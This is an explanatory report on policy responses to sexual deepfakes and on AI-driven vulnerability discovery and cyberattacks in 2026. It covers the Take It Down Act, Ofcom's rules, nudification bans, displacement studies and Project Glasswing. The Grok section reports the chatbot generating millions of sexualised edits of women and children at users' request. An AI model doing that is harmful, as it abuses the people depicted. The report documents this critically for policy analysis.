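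Platforms must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove identical copies, though Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable. This duty doesn't cover a new deepfake of the same person, so the victim has to send another request. Still, if the rule had applied to X in 2024, the platform could hardly have left up a second copy on the same account.

The FTC can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 of them would risk about $5.3 million. A penalty of that size would hurt a small site far more than a company the size of Meta, although large platforms also receive far more requests.

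### Forms, letters and enforcement

Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. X, which had ignored the researchers' nudity reports two years earlier, now had an option that mentioned the Take It Down Act.

Some of the forms were hard to find or use. Bluesky listed deepfakes under "Adult content" and appeared to require an account, although the law also protects people without one, according to the FTC's guidance. Indicator couldn't find an option for deepfakes inside the TikTok and Snapchat apps. It didn't test whether the platforms removed anything. Meta said it had been complying for several months.

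The week before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. On 20 May it sent warning letters to 12 businesses that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said they appeared to be breaking the law by not giving victims a way to request removal, but added that this was not a formal finding.

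Prosecutors have moved faster against individuals. By June 2026 the Justice Department had announced a first conviction and obtained a warrant to seize two websites that published sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*.

No FTC case against a platform appears to be public. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published on 23 September, the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline. Four months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of whether platforms are complying. The law also doesn't require platforms to publish removal figures.

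### Does the law reward wrongful removal?

Many civil liberties groups opposed the law because platforms may delete legal pictures to be safe. Miers calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse images, makes the argument in more detail in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*. The law sets a very short deadline, has no penalty for false requests, and doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted the image appeal. Platforms can face a large penalty for keeping an illegal image but are immune from liability if they remove a legal one in good faith.

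The law gives platforms a financial incentive to remove reported pictures even when the reports are probably wrong. Suppose a moderator thinks there is only a 5% chance that a reported picture breaks the law, and that the FTC would penalise every violation. Keeping the picture then has an expected cost of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650, while removing it carries no penalty. In practice the incentive is weaker, because the FTC will miss most violations and platforms lose something when they annoy users by removing legal pictures.

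Pfefferkorn expects false reports to hurt sex workers and transgender people most, because someone who dislikes their consensual pictures can report the pictures as abuse. She also worries about political speech. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody gets treated worse online than he does.

Pfefferkorn sees some value in the removal duty. Victims in her research feared that employers or new partners would look them up and find the pictures, and a duty to delete the pictures could relieve some of that fear. Nobody can tell yet how common wrongful removals are, so she wants platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. Congress could also require platforms to offer an appeal and penalise deliberately false requests without extending the deadline for real victims.

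### Grok and X

Platforms usually don't control the tool that made a deepfake. Grok was an exception because the same company owned both the chatbot and X. X users could publicly ask Grok to edit a photo, and the result appeared on X. The company could see the request, the picture, the account and the post, and could have stopped the abuse at any of these points.

At the end of December 2025, large numbers of people were asking Grok to put women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or to undress them further. According to Techdirt, Elon Musk, who runs the company behind Grok, joined in by asking it to put his own face on a bikini version of a well-known meme, and commented "perfect". His tone changed as the press began to report on the pictures of children. In early January, X warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded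 it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes part of that warning.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of deepfakes on the forum 4chan, cites an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 190 images a minute. The total was probably extrapolated from a sample, so its accuracy depends on how well the sample represented the rest and on what the reviewers counted as sexualised. The number for children is especially uncertain because they appear in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images, so a sample of 10,000 would include only about 77 images of children, and because reviewers often have to guess a person's age.

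The estimate also doesn't measure the number of victims, because one person may appear in many pictures. It doesn't measure the number of illegal images either, because "sexualised" can include pictures of people in bikinis. Pfefferkorn points out that these don't technically meet the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image. The platforms' duties under that law would not take effect for another four months.

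Even if the true number was several times lower, removing the images one report at a time would have been impractical. A moderator who spent two minutes on each of 3 million pictures would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Hash matching would have helped little at first, because every picture was new. The effective control was for the provider to stop Grok from making such edits.

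X later told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that it had introduced measures to deal with the problem, but Ofcom (2026) did not describe the measures or say how well they worked. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after a report from X. Victims have sued xAI, Grok's developer, and in July 2026 xAI sued one of its users.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and did enough to prevent and remove such content. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and the UK's data protection regulator followed on 3 February.

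The UK's Online Safety Act covered only part of the problem. It applies to X because users share posts with each other. But it generally treats making an image in the separate Grok app, without sharing it there, as a private exchange with a chatbot, so Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in that app. A different law closed part of this gap on 6 February by making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. That law applies to the person who creates or requests the image and did not change Ofcom's powers over the chatbot.

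Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law. Its update of 14 October, in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), narrowed the investigation to illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a fault unrelated to Grok, but it dropped that part of the case after X fixed the problem. It promised another update before the end of the year. X can respond before any final decision. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

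### Ofcom's 2026 requirements

Since 17 March 2025, platforms in the UK have had to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal intimate images, and to remove them swiftly once they know about them. The law did not specify how, but in May 2026 Ofcom added a measure to its codes of practice that calls for checking uploads with hash matching. Its *Statement* (2026) says platforms should use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure took effect on 30 September 2026.

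Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies to pornography sites, file-sharing services and platforms with more than 700,000 monthly UK users if they are at high risk of hosting such images. It also applies to the largest services at medium risk. Platforms have to check the pictures and videos they already hold as well as new ones, but only those that users share publicly. The measure therefore largely misses private groups and disappearing messages, where much of the abuse takes place.

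The code covers wrongful removal in far more detail than the US law. If nobody checked an image before its hash entered the database, the platform should review the first upload that matches that hash. After that, it may remove matches automatically if it has good reason to trust the software. People must still check a suitable share of the matches, and the platform should try to have mistaken hashes removed from the database. At least every six months, it must review whether its settings strike the right balance between missed images and false positives. Users can complain if they think a removal was wrong.

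The UK government told Parliament in June that hash matching would prevent repeat uploads "rather than relying on case-by-case takedown" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Platforms may use another method if they can show that it works equally well. But they still depend on reports or some other kind of detection to find a deepfake that nobody has seen before.

Ofcom began checking compliance three weeks before the deadline. By 26 October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into two pornography sites it did not name, according to *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were connecting to StopNCII. Several others had blocked visitors from the UK, but this leaves British victims' pictures visible everywhere else. Sites that ignore removal duties need other measures, such as cutting off their payments.

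The UK is introducing a 48-hour limit like the American one, and Ofcom (2026) plans to consult by the end of the year on how to include it in the codes. The government is also preparing a ban on nudification tools, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes*.

### The adaptation dates

Sexual deepfakes were available long before Grok. In February 2018, Reddit banned communities that used AI to put celebrities' faces into pornography, according to a news report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). It later became much easier to make a convincing fake of an ordinary person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, most of them on the hosting site Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since the site launched in November 2022. Of the more than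 2,000 models the study examined closely, 96% targeted women.

The date of the first large harm is the least certain. The American school case in 2023 had two known victims, and many others probably never came forward. Large harm had occurred by the time of the Grok episode, but it may have begun earlier. Reddit's ban was an early response, but it covered only one platform, and the UK's removal duties took effect seven years later.

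| Adaptation date | Sexual deepfakes on platforms |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | By February 2018 for face-swapped pornography of celebrities; from November 2022 for downloadable models on Civitai |
| First large documented harm | By January 2026 at the latest, with the Grok images; probably years earlier |
| First institution-wide response | February 2018, with Reddit's ban; 2021 for a voluntary removal scheme across several platforms |
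| Binding duty or standard in force | 17 March 2025 for general UK duties; 19 May 2026 for removal within 48 hours in the US; 30 September 2026 for the UK's hash-matching measure |

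## Cutting off the tools, sites and payments behind sexual deepfakes

Requiring websites to remove sexual deepfakes does little when a site exists to host them. Its owner doesn't want to grant victims' requests and may be impossible to identify. But the site still needs a company to keep it online, a way for visitors to find it and, if it sells anything, a way to take payment. Most companies that provide these services don't make AI models, and each can refuse to serve the site.

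### The services behind the images

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* sorts the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into eleven types. The table covers the ones that are easiest to act on.

| Service | What it contributes | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites | Downloadable models, some made to imitate one person | Models of real people |
| Nudification apps and general chatbots | Fake nudes made from an uploaded photo | The edit itself |
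| App stores | Downloads | A listing |
| Social networks and advertising firms | New customers | Adverts and referral links |
| Search engines | Visitors | A high ranking, or any listing |
| Payment firms | Income | Card payments |
| Hosts and sign-in providers | A working site and an easy login | Their service |

A few large companies provide much of the hosting, sign-in and distribution for nudification tools. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites Indicator's audit of 85 nudification sites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could alter a photo of a woman to show her naked or in a bikini. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times, but that figure counts every download, whatever the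 app was used for. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Search engines also make the images easy to find. In a test of about 6,000 Google searches covering 100 public figures, nearly every search for deepfakes of a named person returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page. In 2025, attorneys general from 47 states asked the main search engines and payment firms to stop supporting this business.

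A single company's refusal to provide service can have a big effect. MrDeepfakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider it didn't name cut it off permanently. Other refusals are easier to get around. When the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people that spring, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

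Closing a site may simply displace abuse to another site or tool. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether abuse moved elsewhere when MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier, on 28 April, so the researchers treated the two events as one.

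The researchers followed three forums from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025. One was the 4chan board where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Forums grow and shrink for many reasons, so a simple comparison of activity before and after April could be misleading. The researchers instead built a synthetic control, an estimate of how active each deepfake section would have been without the two events. They took other sexual sections of the same site and found the weighted mix that best matched the deepfake section before 28 April. They then compared the two afterwards:

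gap in a given week = posts in the deepfake section − (*w*₁ × *x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ × *x*ₙ)

*x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the numbers of posts in the other sections that week, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ add up to 1. Suppose a deepfake section used to get 800 posts a week, which equals 60% of one section's 1,000 posts plus 40% of another's 500. After the events, those two sections get 1,100 and 600 posts, so the same weights predict 900 posts for the deepfake section. If it actually gets 1,300, the gap is 400.

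To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it were the deepfake section. The p-value is the share of sections that departed from their prediction at least as sharply as the deepfake section did. 4chan had only ten usable sections, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.1.

| Section | Average weekly gap after 28 April 2025 | p-value |
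|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 posts | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +11 newly active contributors | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 posts | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 posts | 0.167 |

Activity was clearly above the expected level in five of the seven comparisons and close to it in "Fakes". It was below the expected level in "Celebrities", but the difference could be due to chance. Users of Website B choose their own tags, so some may also have started labelling the same kind of picture differently.

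Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the abuse elsewhere without reducing it. Activity on these forums did not clearly fall, which is good evidence that the bill did not scare off their users. The evidence that the two events caused the increase is weaker. The threat of prosecution may have deterred some people while the closure sent others to these forums, and the study can measure only the combined effect. On Website A, activity began to pull ahead in mid-March, before either event and around the time the UK's platform duties began. An incident also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April.

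Better image generators could also have caused some of the growth, since they would increase the number of AI images but not the amount of ordinary pornography. Former MrDeepfakes users can't account for all of the growth unless that site was far busier than usual at the end. It collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week.

The study also ended almost eight months before the US removal duty took effect, so it can't show whether that duty works. The duty may not change much on these forums, because Website A appears to ignore removal requests and 4chan threads usually disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request.

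### Who makes the images, and of whom

*From Celebrities to Anyone* examined the same 4chan board from 27 January to 8 March 2026, more than eight months after publishing a sexual deepfake became a federal crime. It found 24,105 sexual deepfakes in those 41 days, or nearly 600 a day.

About 56% of the items showed people who weren't celebrities. The software that sorted them was right in 88% of a small test sample, so the true share could be below half. The share was higher among requests, at 75% of 16,876. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of earlier requests and found that the targets were often girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates. Earlier studies had put the share of non-celebrities at 4.7%, but much of that research concerned sites such as MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrities.

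Most of the tools were open-weight models. According to a commercial detector, one family of image models produced about 42% of the fully synthetic images, and a single video model produced two-thirds of the videos. Model-sharing sites have trouble removing modified versions of these models. An archive supplied nearly all the sexual models that users shared on the board. Of those, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

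*From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five deepfakes and together posted 21% of the total. One of them posted 780. These users also started the five threads that drew the most requests, and 17 of them gave others technical advice. Stopping a few of them could therefore reduce both the supply of deepfakes and the number of requests, especially since only 23% of requests received a matching image. But about 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so it is unclear whether a few people or thousands made the other deepfakes.

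New makers may also replace those who leave. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied another 4chan board and found 71 named users who had started posting sexual deepfakes after taking part in other ways. Of these, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught others how to make the images. The teaching may have helped them start, or people who already planned to start may have been more likely to ask for help.

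### Prosecutions and domain seizures

Medeiros and colleagues point out that the US ban on publishing sexual deepfakes doesn't cover people who request the images, teach others to make them or build the tools. In October 2025, one forum user asked whether the new law had led to any arrests, and another replied that it hadn't and that people still posted deepfakes every day. Some experienced users were more cautious and moved to private groups on an encrypted messaging app because they thought the law didn't cover sharing there.

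By June 2026, there had been one conviction and one warrant to seize two websites. That is too little to show whether the law deters anyone, but users can no longer assume that nobody will be prosecuted.

When the government seizes a site's domain, it takes control of the web address and visitors no longer reach the site there. Unless the authorities also take the server or arrest the owner, the owner can put the same files back up under a new address. Website A would be a difficult target because it already has several addresses, registered through different companies, and appears to run on infrastructure linked to Belize.

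### Bans on nudification tools

Most US state laws on sexual deepfakes also focus on individuals. Of the 63 that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reviewed, only five explicitly target technology companies. Among those five, Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed to do, while Arkansas's depends on how someone has used it, so a nudification app that nobody had used yet might break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

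Minnesota went further in May 2026 with the first US ban on nudification technology. From 1 August, the law barred website operators and software developers from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing intimate body parts that the original did not, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies that broke it could face penalties of up to $500,000 and lawsuits from victims.

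xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricts free speech. A district judge refused to suspend the law in September. The main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. Neither decision settled whether the ban violates the US Constitution.

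The European Parliament approved the EU's ban on AI nudification in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Providers must build in adequate safeguards before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026), so the ban can affect a general chatbot as well as an app made for undressing people.

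| Place | What the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Letting users create fake nudes of identifiable people | In force from 1 August; on hold since 2 October |
| UK | Making or supplying nudification tools | New offences created; start date not established |
| EU | Selling, supplying or using AI systems that make such images without consent | In force since 2 December |

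The latest UK development is the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police from 15 October on the new offences.

These bans are most useful against companies that want to operate openly. They also give app stores, hosts and payment firms a simpler reason to refuse service, because those firms no longer have to decide whether a legal product is acceptable. Once someone has an open-weight model on their own computer, they don't depend on any of these companies to run it.

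### When pupils target classmates

Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 of students using AI to make sexual images of classmates. These cases involved at least 600 victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. The real total is probably much higher, given that users of one 4chan board made 12,615 requests for images of non-celebrities in six weeks. Many of those requests had nothing to do with schools, and some people appeared in more than one.

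A school may be the first institution to hear about a deepfake, but it doesn't control the tool that made it or the platform where it spreads. It can find out who has the picture and tell pupils to stop sharing it. Staff should avoid copying or forwarding the picture as evidence, because a sexual image of a child is illegal even if AI made it. They can write down where it is and who reported it, then call the police. The school could also help parents find the platform's removal form.

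The school also has to decide what to do about the pupil who made the picture. Moving that pupil to another class protects the victim better than asking her to move. A criminal case can have lasting consequences for a 14-year-old, but treating the picture as a prank leaves the victim to face classmates who have seen it. If the pupil made it at home on a private phone, the school has less authority to act.

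Preventing sexual deepfakes is harder. Some schools in Australia and South Korea let students remove their photos from the yearbook, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. This takes away one source of pictures, but classmates usually have others, and possible victims have to give up their place in the yearbook.

There is little evidence on how well schools are prepared. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2025 study of teachers' views whose title includes the words "utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this". That is worrying, but it doesn't show how many schools have a plan. A useful survey would ask staff whether they know whom to call about a deepfake and what to do with the image, since a school can have a policy that few of its teachers have read.

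### Is it worth pushing the abuse elsewhere?

Displacement doesn't make a closure pointless. Suppose 10,000 people use a nudification app and make two images each a month, or 20,000 in total. The app closes and 7,000 of them give up. The other 3,000 move to a forum, where they make four images each, or 12,000. The total has fallen by 40%, but a researcher who looked only at the forum would see 12,000 extra images and no benefit. In general, the total falls if

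*s* × *k* < 1

where *s* is the share of users who continue and *k* is how many times as many images each of them makes. In the example, this is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Nobody has measured either number for MrDeepfakes, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied only the forums that stayed open.

People who rely on the easiest tools seem the most likely to give up if those tools are removed. In September 2023, 34 nudification services had 24 million visitors, while Website A's deepfake section had about 11,000 contributors during the whole study. Visitors and contributors aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that easy tools reach far more people than specialist forums. A teenager who sees an advert for an app may try it on a classmate's photo, but is less likely to find a forum and learn to run a model. Removing apps and adverts may therefore help schools even if it has little effect on 4chan.

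There is some evidence that obstacles work. When one nudification app gave itself the right to end its reward schemes and remove users' credits in October 2025, mentions of it on Reddit fell sharply, although some users switched to other apps. After Civitai's ban, a 4chan user complained about being unable to find models of two celebrities. Medeiros and colleagues also found that discussion of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. But their data began in June, after the ban, so they could not compare the rise with discussion before the ban.

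Payment firms have less influence over people who make images for free, as many on 4chan do. Commercial sites can also look for other ways to get paid. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors withdrew, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro.

Driving abuse into private groups means victims and police may never find the images. It still helps a victim who worries about people looking her up, because a picture in a closed group is much less likely to appear in a search for her name. It does little for a pupil whose classmates are already passing the picture around.

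### The adaptation dates

Tools for making sexual deepfakes were available years before most of the companies behind them faced any legal duty. Reddit users were sharing face-swapped pornography of celebrities by December 2017, and an app that undressed photos of women followed in 2019. The date of the first large harm is again uncertain, because although researchers found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress in 2024, many less prominent people had probably become victims by then. Which response counts as the first is also a matter of judgement, because individual companies had removed particular tools earlier. There is no established date for a response by a whole school system.

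| Adaptation date | Tools and services behind sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled availability | By December 2017 for face-swapping; 2019 for an app that undressed photos |
| First large documented harm | By 2024, with the images of members of Congress; probably earlier |
| First institution-wide response | Spring 2025, with Civitai's ban on models of real people |
| Binding duty or standard in force | 1 August 2026 for Minnesota's ban, on hold since 2 October; 2 December 2026 for the EU's; not established for the UK's |

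## Repairing software before attackers have the same models

Software companies had clearer warning about AI than schools or platforms did. In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. Some defenders also had access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, before attackers did. Their head start began on 7 April 2026, when Willison (2026) blogged about the model's restricted launch.

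### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break in or steal data. Whoever finds one normally reports it privately to the program's maintainer, which may be a large company or a single volunteer. The maintainer writes a fix, tests it and releases it as an update, or patch. Users such as hospitals and power companies then have to install the patch. Until they do, their computers remain vulnerable, however quickly the flaw was reported and fixed.

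Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a free encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have fixed it, but an affected device remains vulnerable until it receives the new version, often through its manufacturer.

The figures in the table come from two sources. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on the programme that gives defenders early access to the model. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the American phone company Verizon's annual study of data breaches.

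| Step | Who does it | Recent figures | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Researchers and companies | Over ten times faster with Mythos Preview, according to several partners | Access to a capable model |
| Check and report it | Security specialists | 1,752 of 6,202 possible serious flaws checked by 22 May 2026 | Specialists' time |
| Write the fix | Maintainers | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw | Maintainers' time |
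| Release it | Software companies and projects | Details usually public within 90 days of discovery | Testing and release schedules |
| Install it | Hospitals, utilities and firms | 43 days (median) | Staff, downtime and old equipment |

On these figures, it takes about 57 days to write and install a fix. If AI could write every fix instantly, the wait would shrink by only a quarter.

By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for the 90 days in the table, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, to give users time to install it. With a median installation time of 43 days, almost half of installations would still be unfinished when the details became public.

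### Early access for defenders

About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April and within roughly a month had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The following month, Bengio and colleagues reported that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Most of these flaws were probably there already, so the increase doesn't mean software has become worse.

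Defenders' head start was shorter than it looks, because AISI saw a similar jump in ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. After that release, defenders' advantage also depended on how well OpenAI could prevent misuse of GPT-5.5.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity. By 22 May, specialists had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model estimated. That is a good result for an automated search, but at that rate, sending all 6,202 to maintainers unchecked would have produced about 580 false reports. A specialist has to reproduce each flaw, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. If this took one working day per flaw,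 the remaining 4,450 would keep one person busy for about 20 years.

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and other people were already flooding them with low-quality bug reports written by AI. Several told Anthropic they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. That share would probably rise because most of the reports were recent, and it may already have been higher because Anthropic could have missed fixes that nobody announced. But Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

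Companies that fix their own code can move faster, plausibly because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This figure is about Anthropic's own product and doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

The number of fixes kept growing. In November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. He also said large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Their customers then had to install those updates.

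### Why installing takes so long

Software users were already falling behind on fixes before the new models arrived. Verizon found that from November 2024 to October 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. That figure presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing, so the typical wait is probably longer. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

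AI can help with that decision, but people still have to test a patch and find a time to restart the system. A hospital can't switch off a scanner while patients are waiting for it, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Some old equipment runs software that its maker no longer updates, so the owner has to replace the equipment or isolate it from the network. Horne criticised organisations for keeping such systems running and delaying upgrades to save money.

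In 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. One way to cope is to fix the most dangerous flaws first, which CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, made compulsory for federal agencies on 10 June. Agencies must check whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can fully automate an attack on it, whether an attack could give them control of it, and whether they are already exploiting the flaw. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in.

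At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to manage CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. A 2021 directive also set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Neither directive binds hospitals, utilities or private companies.

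### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said AI would transform both attack and defence within months. On 3 November Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws in step with the number being discovered.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the second concerned attacks on known weaknesses, not newly discovered ones. The attackers combined software made for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

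ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July, attracted the most attention. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but this seems to have done little to stop its spread. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the pages belonged to researchers and security testers.

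On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. It didn't name the victims or say how many there were. Earlier that week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

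These statements are good evidence that attackers were using AI, since both the NCSC and the FBI identified specific tools. They can't show what share of all attacks involved AI, or how many would have happened without it. The NCSC noted that today's tools are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, so it may have missed quieter AI-assisted attacks. Attacks with ARTEX may also be easier to recognise than those carried out by hand. Officials attributed most of a series of widespread US technology outages that autumn to technical problems rather than attacks.

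### What Japan's breach reports measure

Japan has the most detailed numbers. According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), Japan's data protection regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in all of September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, about five times as many per day. From April to mid-October it received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year. The true totals are probably higher, because the figures exclude banks and phone companies.

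The regulator counted break-ins whether or not the attacker used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so some of the October reports may concern older break-ins. Companies may also have looked harder for breaches once the attacks were in the news.

Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider may affect many of its customers. On 13 November attackers broke into a service run by the company Plaid, exposing data from about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies had filed its own report, that attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. In a private survey, cloud services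 accounted for 52 of 237 breaches in November, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

The timing and the NCSC's account of what happened in Britain are consistent with more AI-assisted attacks, but Japan's figures alone can't show how much of the increase AI caused. To measure this, investigators would have to record which tools attackers used in each case and count attacks separately from affected companies.

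### Was ordinary good practice enough?

The NCSC concluded that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker lacked. But the speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed. Attackers can now find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency said organisations could have prevented nearly everything it saw by following standard advice, such as installing updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in.

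If that is right, early access to Mythos Preview had little to do with the outcome in autumn, because the programme mostly uncovered new flaws and the attackers succeeded with old weaknesses. Even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws that already had a patch. However, the NCSC was judging only the incidents it knew about, so its conclusion may not hold for undetected attacks.

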